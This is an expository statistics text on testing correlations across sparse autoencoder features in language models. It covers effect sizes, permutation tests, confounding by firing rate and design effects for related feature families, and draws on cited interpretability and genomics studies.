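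Yet r² is only 0.0025, so abstractness accounts for 0.25% of the variation in effects. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more abstract of two randomly chosen concepts would have the larger effect about 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same correlation gives very different p-values in samples of different sizes:

| Number of features | t | p-value | 95% interval for the correlation |
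|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.15 to 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.035 to 0.065 |
| 65,536 | 12.8 | about 10⁻³⁷ | 0.042 to 0.058 |

For a small correlation r across n features, t is roughly r√n. If r stays the same, four times as many features double the t-value, while merely doubling the number of features roughly squares the p-value. The number of features is partly the researcher's choice. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used published dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. If the correlation stayed at 0.05, switching to the larger dictionary would lower the p-value by about 27 powers of ten, although many of the additional features would be split versions of the old ones.

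To get the interval, the researcher transforms r into ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert both ends back into correlations. More features make the interval narrower, but it stays centred near 0.05.

A very small p-value can also come from a strong correlation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined 300 features in each of four language models. In GPT-2 small, steering a feature tended to disturb more features in a later layer when the steered feature's direction was close to those of other features. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the values, was 0.466, with p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. In the invented dictionary, a correlation of only 0.067 would give the same p-value, but it would account for 0.4% of the variation, compared with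 about 22% in GPT-2 small.

Some null hypotheses are so easy to reject that the p-value carries almost no information. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports p < 10⁻³⁰⁰ both for an ablation that lowered a model's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and for one that lowered it by 82.1. The observations in these tests were prompts rather than features, and only prompts the model had answered correctly were used, so an ablation could turn right answers into wrong ones but not the reverse. The null hypothesis was that both kinds of change are equally likely, so ten wrong answers are enough for a p-value below 0.001. Ablating random features of similar activity also lowered accuracy significantly in all 12 cases. The sizes of the drops are more useful. Where ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, ablating random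 ones lowered it by 1.7 on average.

### Choosing the smallest effect worth reporting

Before running the test, a researcher should decide how large a correlation would have to be to matter, and then compare the confidence interval with that value instead of with zero. Suppose the smallest correlation that matters is 0.1 in either direction. With 16,384 features, the interval runs from 0.035 to 0.065, entirely below 0.1, so the data are good evidence that the relation is too weak to matter, despite the p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 features, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11, so the data don't show whether the relation is strong enough to matter.

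The threshold depends on what the result is for, so there is no formula for it. If a researcher wants to set steering strengths from abstractness ratings, the threshold could be the lowest correlation at which this works better than using one strength for every feature. A researcher testing a theory could use the smallest correlation that the theory predicts.

Ordinary variation in the measurements can also guide the choice of threshold. Khan and colleagues measured how strongly they had to steer a feature before a model refused more requests. They counted only rises of at least 10 percentage points in the refusal rate, because in pilot runs the rate had varied by 3 to 4 points with the wording of the prompts. They found similar correlations with thresholds of 5, 15 and 20 points. A threshold that a researcher picks after seeing the result is no safeguard, because they can always set it just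 below the correlation they found.

### Features that fire together and point the same way

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, report some of the most extreme significance figures in research on SAE features. They studied an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions. In brains, neighbouring neurons often share a function, so Li and colleagues called their groups of features "lobes". The analysis had six steps:

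1. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features had an activation above 1 somewhere in each block.
2. For each pair of features, they measured how strongly the two tended to fire in the same blocks. They tried five measures, and the phi coefficient worked best. If both features fire in a blocks, neither fires in d blocks, and only the first or only the second fires in b and c blocks, then φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). This is the ordinary correlation between two on-or-off records.
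3. They grouped the features into clusters by co-firing, without using their directions.
4. Separately, they grouped the features by the cosine similarity of their directions, without using their firing.
5. They compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance.
6. They trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-firing cluster from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%.

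With two clusters, one contained features that fired mostly on code and mathematics, and the other contained those that fired on English text. With three, the English features split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then tested both comparisons against chance. They shuffled the direction-cluster labels among the features and recomputed the mutual information. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. They also replaced every feature's direction with a random one and retrained the classifier. The real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that with random directions. They concluded that the lobes are real.

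At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues also searched for parallel relations between concepts, such as country to capital, and found mostly noise among the SAE features. In the model's own activations, these relations became much clearer once the researchers removed irrelevant directions, one of which mainly encoded word length. At the largest scale, they tested the null hypothesis that the feature directions form a cloud with the same spread in every direction. The spread was very uneven, more so at layer 12 than at layers 0 and 24. A trained dictionary is very unlikely to satisfy that null hypothesis, so the difference between layers is more informative than the rejection.

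### What rejecting the two nulls establishes

Shuffling the labels keeps the size of every cluster but breaks any link between a feature's direction and its firing. The null hypothesis is that every assignment of the direction labels to features is equally likely. With random directions, the null hypothesis is that a feature's direction contains no information about its co-firing cluster. Any link, however weak and whatever its cause, makes both hypotheses false. Li and colleagues therefore have convincing evidence that direction and co-firing are linked among this SAE's features, but the significance figures don't show how strong the link is or where it comes from.

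Because of how an SAE works, we should expect features with similar directions to tend to fire together even if the model had no brain-like organisation. Two features with similar encoder weights tend to fire on the same tokens, and a feature's encoder weights tend to resemble its direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between a feature's encoder weights and its direction in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The encoder is probably not the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues counted features as firing together if they fired anywhere in the same 256 tokens, which also reflects the topic of the text. Neither null hypothesis separates the effect of topic from the effect of the encoder.

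### Why 954 standard deviations is not a p-value

The distance in standard deviations is

z = (observed value − average of the shuffled values) / standard deviation of the shuffled values

Converting z into a p-value requires knowing the shape of the null distribution. If the shuffled values followed a normal distribution, 954 standard deviations would correspond to a p-value of about 10 to the power of −198,000, but no set of shuffles could confirm that the distribution stays normal that far from its centre. Whatever the distribution's shape, the probability of a value at least z standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/z². That limit is about 1 in 900,000 for z = 954 and 1 in 5,500 for z = 74, assuming we know the mean and standard deviation exactly.

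The distance is also a poor measure of the relation's strength. Suppose each grouping had divided 16,384 features into two equal clusters. If the two groupings agreed on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance, the mutual information would be about 954 standard deviations above its shuffled average. The standard deviation of a correlation under shuffling is about 1/√n, so even a perfect correlation over 16,384 features would be only 128 standard deviations from zero. We therefore can't rank two results by their distances unless they use the same statistic and the same number of features.

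Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen encountered a related problem in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). They looked for features whose average activations differed between two sets of texts, and shuffled the texts between the sets to see what differences would arise by chance. After shuffling, the spread across features is mostly reconstruction noise, and dividing by it inflates the standardised scores, so they compared the raw differences instead.

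A permutation test can give a p-value without any assumption about shape. If a researcher makes B random shuffles and b of them give a result at least as extreme as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1 stands for the real data. Under the null hypothesis, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. Its probability of ranking first is 1/(B + 1), which is the lowest possible p-value. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 200 shuffles, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/201, or just under 0.005. A p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, as in the invented example, would require almost 7 billion shuffles.

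*Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) tests correlations with both a formula and a permutation test. The researchers trained an SAE with 22,528 features on a model of fluid flow and correlated each feature's activity over time with enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, for which the formula gave p = 3.33 × 10⁻³¹. The permutation test used 100 shuffles, so it can't give a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.01. More tellingly, about 10% of all features exceeded the level set by the shuffles, so the researchers concluded that enstrophy doesn't distinguish features well.

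A report can accurately state "none of 999 shuffles reached the observed value, p = 0.001". The shuffles are not enough to support a p-value of zero, or one calculated from z by assuming a normal distribution.

### Stricter nulls

A good null hypothesis keeps everything about the data except the property under study. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), researchers matched features between SAEs trained from different random starting weights, and tested whether the effect of ablating one feature carried over to its match. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, compared with none of 4,608 pairs when the matches were shuffled. The researchers note that the shuffle changes only the matching, so it can't isolate any effect of what the decoders learned.

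*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a harder test of a method that uses SAE features to match equivalent terms, for example across languages, and gives rare features more weight. To find out whether the weighting alone explained their results, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and the same average sparsity. They had registered in advance that they would keep the claim in their title only if the trained SAE was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The random encoder did worse than even the model's plain activations in every comparison. However, it matched the trained SAE's sparsity only on average. Half the time it had 50 or fewer active features, and 11% of its features never fired on a calibration sample.

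Similar controls could make the tests in *The Geometry of Concepts* more informative, though the ones suggested here are not established practice. To reduce the overlap that the encoder produces by itself, a researcher could count two features as firing together only when they fire on different tokens of a block. They could also shuffle labels only among features that fire about equally often, repeat the analysis on an SAE with a trained encoder and random directions, or leave out features that never fire. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a study of 40 published dictionaries, points out that features that never fire still have directions. These features therefore affect measures of geometry without affecting what the model computes.

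### Firing rate as a common cause

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Firing rates vary widely within a dictionary and affect what the SAE learns. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset for testing SAEs, uses firing rates that follow a power law, with a few very common features and many rare ones. SAEs learn the rare features less well. Firing rate can therefore produce a correlation between two otherwise unrelated properties.

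Suppose that in the invented dictionary, firing rate correlates at 0.3 with abstractness, perhaps because abstract concepts apply to more texts, and at 0.2 with the effect on output. If firing rate were the only connection between abstractness and effect, and the relations were linear, we would expect the two to correlate at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. That is slightly more than the observed 0.05. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing the part of each property that firing rate predicts:

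partial r = (0.05 − 0.3 × 0.2) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.2²)) ≈ −0.01

Its p-value is about 0.17, and its 95% interval runs from −0.026 to 0.005. The original p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ was correct for its null hypothesis, because abstractness and effect do correlate in these data. Shuffling the abstractness ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it also breaks the link between abstractness and firing rate.

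Khan and colleagues measured how closely the activity of each of 75 features in Gemma 2 9B followed that of other features, and compared this co-activation score with the strength needed to steer the feature. The correlation was 0.328, with p = 0.004. But 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 prompts used, so their co-activation scores were all exactly zero. The correlation mostly reflected the difference between features that fired and features that didn't. Among the 16 that fired, the p-value was 0.38. That doesn't rule out a relation, because with so few features even a correlation of 0.45 would not be significant.

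Rarity can also distort measures of overlap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted a feature as new if it seldom fired on the same inputs as any feature of an ordinary SAE. A rare feature overlaps little with anything, so it looks new. To allow for this, the paper drew 20 random sets of inputs for each feature, each the same size as the set that the feature fired on. Many of the random sets also looked new, so rarity accounted for part of the score.

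### Partial correlation or matching

A partial correlation uses every feature and is on the same scale as the original correlation, but it removes only the linear part of a confounder's influence. Firing rates span several orders of magnitude, so it usually makes sense to take their logarithm first and plot the data to check for curved relationships.

Measurement error is a more serious problem in large samples. Suppose firing rate fully explains a correlation of 0.06 between abstractness and effect, but the researcher estimated the rates from so little text that 30% of the variation in the estimates is noise. The partial correlation would then be about 0.02 instead of zero. With 16,384 features, its p-value would be about 0.016, and the researcher would wrongly report that the relation remains after adjusting for firing rate.

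Matching compares features that are already alike. In the invented example, a researcher could pair each highly abstract concept with a concrete one of nearly the same firing rate and compare the effects within pairs. This doesn't assume a linear relation, and anyone can inspect the pairs. But it discards features without a good partner, so the result holds only for the features that remain. Noisy estimates of firing rate weaken matching just as they weaken a partial correlation.

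Liu and Deng used matching to study features whose directions promote a coherent group of words. They paired each with a feature from the same layer that promoted no such group, had a direction of nearly the same length and fired at the same position in the same prompt. They sampled 100 features per layer, but at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B they found partners for only 51. In 88% to 100% of pairs across 16 layers in two models, ablating the word-promoting feature changed the score of its top word more than ablating its partner did. These percentages are easier to interpret than a p-value. Part of the gap was inevitable, though, because the test used the first feature's own top word, and there was no particular reason to expect its partner to affect that word.

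Duan used both approaches to study how consistently a feature steers the model across different texts. Duan first removed the part of the consistency scores that was predictable from the size of the effect, the steering strength and the feature's natural activation. Properties of the features still predicted what was left in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly at all in Gemma 2 2B. Duan then compared groups of features matched on the predicted size of their effects. In Pythia-70M, the measured sizes still differed significantly between the groups, so researchers should check again after the experiment that the groups match.

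Whether to adjust for firing rate depends on the question. If abstract concepts have larger effects partly because they occur more often, firing rate is part of the explanation, and adjusting for it removes part of a real difference. The partial correlation of −0.01 is evidence that abstract concepts don't have larger effects than equally common concrete ones, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they have slightly larger effects overall.

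### Why almost any two properties correlate

Firing rate is one of many possible common causes, and it is impossible to adjust for all of them. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1990 that everything in psychology correlates with everything else to some extent, which he called the "crud factor". He and David Lykken tested all 105 pairs of 15 items from a survey of 57,000 Minnesota school students, and every pair was significantly related.

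The same is probably true of SAE features, because one training run produced the whole dictionary and researchers compute most properties of its features from the same weights and texts. The true correlation between two such properties is unlikely to be exactly zero, and with enough features a test will detect any difference from zero. If a theory predicts only the direction of a correlation, the test then has about an even chance of giving it significant support, even if the theory is wrong.

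Suppose the true correlations between arbitrary pairs of feature properties have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about three quarters of the pairs would be significantly correlated at the 0.05 level, and the correlation between abstractness and effect would be ordinary. A researcher could estimate this spread by correlating the measured effects with properties that should be irrelevant, such as the number of letters in each feature's label. If many of these correlations reach 0.05, the result for abstractness needs no special explanation.

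A small correlation can still matter, partly because noisy measurements make correlations look weaker than they are. If noise accounts for half the variation in the abstractness ratings and 60% of the variation in the measured effects, an observed correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a true one of about 0.11. Khan and colleagues suspect a similar weakening in their own results, because their keyword search for refusals found only 57.5% of them. Slight tendencies can also add up when a model has dozens of features active on each token.

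A precise estimate can also rule out large effects. The interval from 0.035 to 0.065 is strong evidence that abstractness is not a major influence on the measured effects in this dictionary. A study of 100 concepts, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.24, could not rule out a correlation four times as large as the one observed.

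## Allowing for concepts that are not independent

The p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the interval from 0.035 to 0.065 both assume that the 16,384 features are independent. If many of them are closely related, each additional feature adds less information than an independent one would, and the correlation of 0.05 is less certain than the p-value and interval suggest. For simplicity, we assume here that firing rate doesn't explain the correlation, so dependence is the only remaining problem.

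### Why features come in families

Split features are the clearest example of concepts that are not independent. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two features with close directions in one dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. One is active on the verb "has", and the other on "have" and "had". A researcher who steered both would probably measure nearly the same effect twice, and people would probably rate them as equally abstract.

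Related but distinct concepts also overlap. If the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, steering along one also moves the activations half as far along the other.

Features also fire together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recorded which features of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B were active on each token. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They then linked the high-scoring pairs into clusters, such as one for the months of the year. A cluster in Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature in it was always active, and others were also active for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature was more active than the "all of" feature for "many of", and less active for "almost all of".

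These clusters became smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries, but the features of a large dictionary still may not be independent. For example, features for "has" and "have" can be near-duplicates without ever firing together, because the two words are different tokens.

### The design effect

Statisticians met this problem long ago in surveys, where people from one village resemble one another. Call a group of related features a family, and suppose that each family has *m* members. In a regression of effect on abstractness, the error in the slope is proportional to the sum of xᵢeᵢ over all features. Here xᵢ is feature *i*'s abstractness relative to the average, and eᵢ is the part of its effect that the regression line doesn't predict. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus all the covariances. If the features are independent, the covariances are zero. If they come in families,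 each feature also has a covariance with each of its *m* − 1 relatives, which on average is ρₓρₑ times as large as a variance. The total variance therefore grows by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ

where

- m is the number of features in a family,
- ρₓ is the correlation between the abstractness ratings of two features from the same family, and
- ρₑ is the correlation between their prediction errors.

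Dividing the number of features by the design effect gives the effective number of concepts, which is the number of independent concepts that would give the same precision. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, call the formula a useful approximation. It is exact when all families have the same size and ρₓ is 1.

Suppose the 16,384 features belong to 200 families of about 82. The observed correlation is 0.05 throughout.

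| ρₓρₑ | Design effect | Effective number of concepts | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16,384 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.035 to 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | about 9,100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.029 to 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | about 1,800 | 0.03 | 0.004 to 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 25.3 | about 650 | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| 1 | 82 | 200 | 0.5 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

A product of 0.1 can come from moderate resemblance within a family, with ratings that correlate at 0.5 and errors that correlate at 0.2. The result stops being significant at the 0.05 level once the product passes about 0.12. With a product of 0.3, the interval also extends beyond 0.1, the smallest correlation that mattered in the earlier example, so we can no longer conclude that the relation is negligible.

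Weak correlations matter when families are large. Cameron and Miller describe a study by the economist Brent Moulton of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The errors of two people in the same state correlated at only 0.032. But the sample averaged 387 people per state, and a variable measured for the whole state has ρₓ = 1, so the design effect was 13.3. The correct standard errors were 3.7 times those from the usual formula.

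The design effect exceeds 1 only if both correlations are above zero, so the effective number depends on the property being tested as well as on the dictionary. For example, the number of letters in a feature's label probably has little to do with the feature's family. A test of label length could therefore have an effective number close to 16,384 in the same dictionary where a test of abstractness has 1,800.

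The design effect also limits what a researcher gains from a larger dictionary. Suppose a dictionary with 65,536 features only splits the 200 families more finely, and the product stays at 0.1. The effective number then rises from about 1,800 to about 1,950, and adding more features in the same way could never raise it above 2,000. The p-value for a correlation of 0.05 would fall from 0.034 to 0.027, whereas the formula for independent features would give about 10⁻³⁷.

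Real families vary in size, which increases the design effect. To account for this, Cameron and Miller replace m − 1 with the average size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. If the 200 families average 82 features with a standard deviation of 82, a product of 0.1 gives a design effect of about 17 and a p-value of 0.12.

### The same error in genomics

Biologists made this mistake with genes in the 2000s. Researchers typically measured the activity of thousands of genes in a small number of people, some of them ill. They listed the genes whose activity differed between the ill and the healthy, then tested whether a known set of genes, such as those involved in one biological process, was over-represented on the list. The most popular method counted genes in a two-by-two table and tested the table as if the genes were independent of each other.

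Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, point out that the urn model reverses the roles of people and genes, so the sample size becomes the number of genes. The p-value then describes repeating the experiment with new genes and the same people, while a biologist would repeat it with new people and the same genes. The model also assumes that genes are independent, which is false because the expression levels of genes that work together rise and fall together. They call the resulting p-values "wildly anti-conservative", meaning far too small. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found that tests which shuffle genes are extremely sensitive to correlation between them, and that this correlation was too large to ignore even in uniform cell populations from genetically identical animals.

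A researcher who asks whether the features for animals have larger steering effects than all other features is running a gene-set test with features in place of genes. Wu and Smyth's remedy carries over too. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes their test statistic as

t = (average inside the set − average outside) / (s√(VIF/m + 1/(N − m)))

with VIF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ̄. Here m is the number of genes in the set, N is the number of all genes, s is the typical spread, and ρ̄ is the average correlation within the set. VIF, the variance inflation factor, is the design effect with ρₓ = 1, because every gene in the set has the same value of the predictor, namely "in the set".

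The formula also gives the rate of false positives in a test that ignores the correlation. For a set of 100 genes among many thousands, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 16% of the time if ρ̄ is 0.01 and 42% if ρ̄ is 0.05. In the invented dictionary, the standard test of abstractness would give false positives 52% of the time if the design effect is 9.1 and 70% if it is 25.3.

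In *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, the correction reduced sets of 1,538, 611 and 649 gene transcripts from three datasets to the equivalent of 5.4, 45.7 and 13.6 independent ones. The largest set had the smallest equivalent number because its average correlation was 0.185, which limits that number to 1/0.185, or 5.4, however many transcripts the set contains. That correlation was estimated from little data and may be too high.

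With this correction, *camera* removed the false finding in all seven datasets that *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* examined, but it also missed the true finding in two of them. Partly for this reason, RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, the manual for the software, suggests a fixed correlation of 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and useful rankings. For the set of 1,538 transcripts, that would give an inflation factor of about 16 instead of 285.

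Goeman and Bühlmann discuss another remedy, shuffling the labels "ill" and "healthy" among the people. Each person's genes stay together, so the shuffled data keep all the correlations between genes. This changes the null hypothesis to "no gene differs between the groups", which is stricter than "this set differs no more than the others". According to *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, shuffling also works poorly with fewer than about seven people per group, because there are too few ways to rearrange the labels.

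Researchers can use this approach whenever the property under test comes from labelled texts. For example, to test whether animal features are over-represented among the features that track sentiment, they can shuffle which reviews are labelled favourable and repeat the whole screen. Abstractness ratings are assigned to the concepts themselves, so there are no text labels to shuffle, and researchers have to account for the families directly.

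### When the observations are pairs

Some tests across concepts use pairs of concepts as observations, for example to check whether concepts with similar meanings have similar directions. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so a correlation of 0.001 would have a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰ by the standard formula. That formula assumes the pairs are independent, but each feature belongs to 16,383 of them, and an unusual direction for one feature affects all of its pairs.

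Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, show how far this can mislead. They asked whether a language model arranges words for states of water in the same way as the matching temperatures. They did not use SAE features for the main test. Instead, they represented each concept, as Bal did, by a difference between average activation vectors, here from Gemma 2 2B. The test then had five steps:

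1. They gave each of 18 water words a temperature, such as 1 °C for "icy water", 100 °C for "boiling water" and 105 °C for "steam".
2. They placed the words on three ladders from cold to warm and computed the differences between the vectors on each ladder, for example "boiling water" minus "icy water". This gave 49 differences.
3. For each difference, they computed the matching one between temperatures, here 100 °C minus 1 °C.
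4. They measured the cosine distance between every two of the 49 water differences, which gave 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 distances, and did the same for the temperatures.
5. They computed the rank correlation between the two lists of 1,176 distances.

At layer 10 the correlation was 0.62. Cowley and colleagues then shuffled which word went with which temperature 5,000 times, rebuilding the differences and recomputing the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, even though these mappings were wrong.

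The two lists agree to some extent even when the mapping is nonsense, because many of the differences share a word. Suppose the vectors for three concepts x, y and z have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then y − x and z − x have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain −x, and y − x and z − y have a similarity of −0.5. Two differences with no concept in common have a similarity of 0. These similarities don't depend on what the concepts mean. About a fifth of the 1,176 pairs share a word, and these pairs are in the same places in both lists under any mapping.

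The standard formula treats the 1,176 distances as independent and compares the correlation with zero. It would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁵ for the true mapping, which has a correlation of 0.62, but also about 10⁻²⁷ for a typical wrong mapping, which has a correlation of 0.31. The permutation test compares the true mapping's correlation with those of wrong mappings. Only 5% of these exceeded 0.41 and none reached 0.62, so p ≈ 0.0002, the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles allow.

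This is a form of the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967 for studying clusters of disease. It requires shuffling the concepts rather than the pairs, which in a table of distances means putting the rows and columns in the same new order. Shuffling the 1,176 distances individually would destroy the pattern of shared words, the shuffled correlations would average zero, and the test would be wrong in the same way as the formula.

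The formula can give too small a p-value even when the null distribution is centred on zero. Cowley and colleagues also compared the distances between the 18 concept vectors without first taking differences, and the correlations for wrong mappings then averaged zero. For Celsius at layer 10, the correlation was 0.33 over 153 pairs. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.00003 for this correlation, but the permutation test gave 0.0026, roughly 80 times as large.

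Cowley and colleagues matched six roles across five professions, so that "doctor", "patient" and "clinic" corresponded to "lawyer", "client" and "law firm". For medicine and law, the correlation was 0.84 over 105 pairs of differences. The formula would give a p-value near 10⁻²⁸, but the permutation test gave 0.149. With only six roles, 60 of the 105 pairs have a role in common, so wrong mappings also give high correlations. For law and real estate, the true mapping's correlation was 0.81, and 47% of the wrong mappings did at least as well. Only two of the ten pairs of professions passed the permutation test.

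### Feature overlap and other models

Cowley and colleagues checked whether SAE features could explain the match between water and temperature. They ran the same texts through a published SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 10 and took the 20 features that responded most strongly to each concept. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none of these features in common, and neither did "steam" and 105 °C. The features that overlapped were general. For example, "ice", "hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet" each shared one feature with their temperatures, which was for winter weather and clothing.

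The average Jaccard similarity was 0.016 for matching concepts and 0.012 for concepts that didn't match. Two sets of 20 features with one in common have a similarity of 0.026, so both averages correspond to less than one shared feature. Cowley and colleagues conclude that SAEs would not have revealed the relation. This conclusion is fair for a search based on shared features, but they didn't test whether the directions of the features have a matching arrangement. A low overlap doesn't prove that two concepts are independent, because they can be related in a model without sharing any of their strongest features.

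The main result held in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion parameters. The temperature match passed the permutation test at all nine layers in all three models. Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors at four layers in each model. "Argument is war" and "importance is size" passed at all four layers in every model. "Ideas are food" passed at four layers in Gemma, two in OLMo and three in Qwen, but its result at layer 10 in Gemma was no longer significant when they removed one weak pair of concepts.

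### Remedies and their assumptions

Researchers can allow for families in several ways when testing single concepts. All but the simplest permutation tests treat different families as independent, yet they can still give very different results on the same data. In the table, ratings within a family correlate at 0.5 and errors at 0.2, so the product of the two correlations is 0.1.

| Method | Further assumption | Approximate p-value |
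|---|---|---|
| Averaging within families | the relation between family averages is the one of interest | 0.27 |
| Cluster-robust errors | there are many families and none dominates | 0.03 |
| Cluster bootstrap | there are many families and none dominates | 0.03 |
| Shuffling whole families | families are interchangeable | 0.03 |
| Mixed model with family intercepts | every family has the same slope and no subfamilies | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

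The researcher can average abstractness and effect within each family, then correlate the 200 averages. This is easy to explain and hard to get wrong, but it ignores all differences within families and gives small and large families equal weight. The relationship between families can also differ from the relationship within them. For example, abstract families could have larger effects than concrete ones even if the more abstract features in every family had smaller effects.

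**Cluster-robust errors.** This method keeps the ordinary slope and changes only its standard error. The researcher adds up xᵢeᵢ within each family, squares each family's total, and adds the squares:

variance of the slope = (sum over families of (sum of xᵢeᵢ in the family)²) / (sum of all xᵢ²)²

Features in a family may depend on one another in any way, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate ρₓ or ρₑ. But each squared total is a very rough estimate, so the result is reliable only when it averages over many families. Cameron and Miller say that "too few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 families of equal size. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, use 50 as the minimum and put the real error rate of a 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*,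 warn that the problem can arise even with many groups. One huge family among 200 small ones is enough to cause it.

A **cluster bootstrap** works like an ordinary bootstrap but resamples whole families, with all their features, instead of single features. It works for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a partial rank correlation. It has the same problem when there are few families or their sizes are very uneven, because the result then depends mostly on how often the largest family is drawn.

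Shuffling abstractness ratings individually breaks up each family's ratings, and the resulting p-value is as misleading as the formula's. The ratings in a family have to move together as a block. This is simple if every family has a single rating. Otherwise a block can only replace another of the same size, which severely limits the possible shuffles when families differ in size. A researcher can also shuffle ratings within each family, but that tests only whether abstractness matters among closely related concepts.

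**Mixed models.** A mixed model gives each family its own intercept, which shifts all the family's features up or down by the same amount. Comparing features within a family then cancels the error they share, which is why the p-value in the table is so small. If the model's assumptions hold, that p-value is correct, and the other methods discard usable information.

These assumptions are strong, however. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) explains that an effect may lose its significance once the statistical model allows it to differ between groups. Suppose abstractness increases the effect in some families and reduces it in others, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3. Allowing for this would give a p-value of about 0.03. Near-duplicates inside a family, such as "has" and "have", also violate the assumption that relatives are independent apart from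 their shared shift.

Adding more terms doesn't always help. Bates and colleagues reanalysed a psychology experiment with 56 people and 32 test items. An earlier paper had fitted 72 parameters just to describe how people and items varied, far more than the data supported. The software still gave plausible-looking estimates with no obvious sign of trouble, though in this case the simpler models led to the same main conclusions.

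For a question about a whole dictionary, cluster-robust errors or a cluster bootstrap are the safest default if there are at least 50 families of roughly similar size. A mixed model is a useful addition if it allows the slope to vary. If the two approaches give very different results, the difference is worth investigating, because the relation within families may differ from the relation between them.

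Pairs need separate treatment because each pair belongs to two concepts and often to two families. Shuffling concept labels accounts for pairs that share a concept, but it assumes that any concept could take any other's place. In the temperature study, Cowley and colleagues shuffled words across all three ladders. "Hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet" have similar temperatures, but a model may also represent them similarly because they are all winter weather. The true mapping could do better than the shuffled ones partly for that reason. Shuffling only within each ladder would be a stricter test, but it wouldn't fully remove the problem because most of those words are on the same ladder.

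### Choosing the families

All these methods need a list of families, and nobody knows the right one for an SAE. Labels are a poor basis for grouping features. He et al. compare two features whose directions are far apart but which Neuronpedia labels "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". Grouping by label would probably put these in the same family. It could also separate the features for "has" and "have", because one label is about possession and the other is about the word "have".

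Clusters based on firing have a different weakness because they depend on practical choices, such as a size limit. Clarke and colleagues removed weak links until the largest cluster had no more than 200 features, which left many features on their own. A different limit would have produced different families. In Gemma 2 2B they also had to ignore special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, because features that fired on them seemed strongly linked. Li and colleagues instead found two or three "lobes" in a dictionary, which are far too few for any of these methods.

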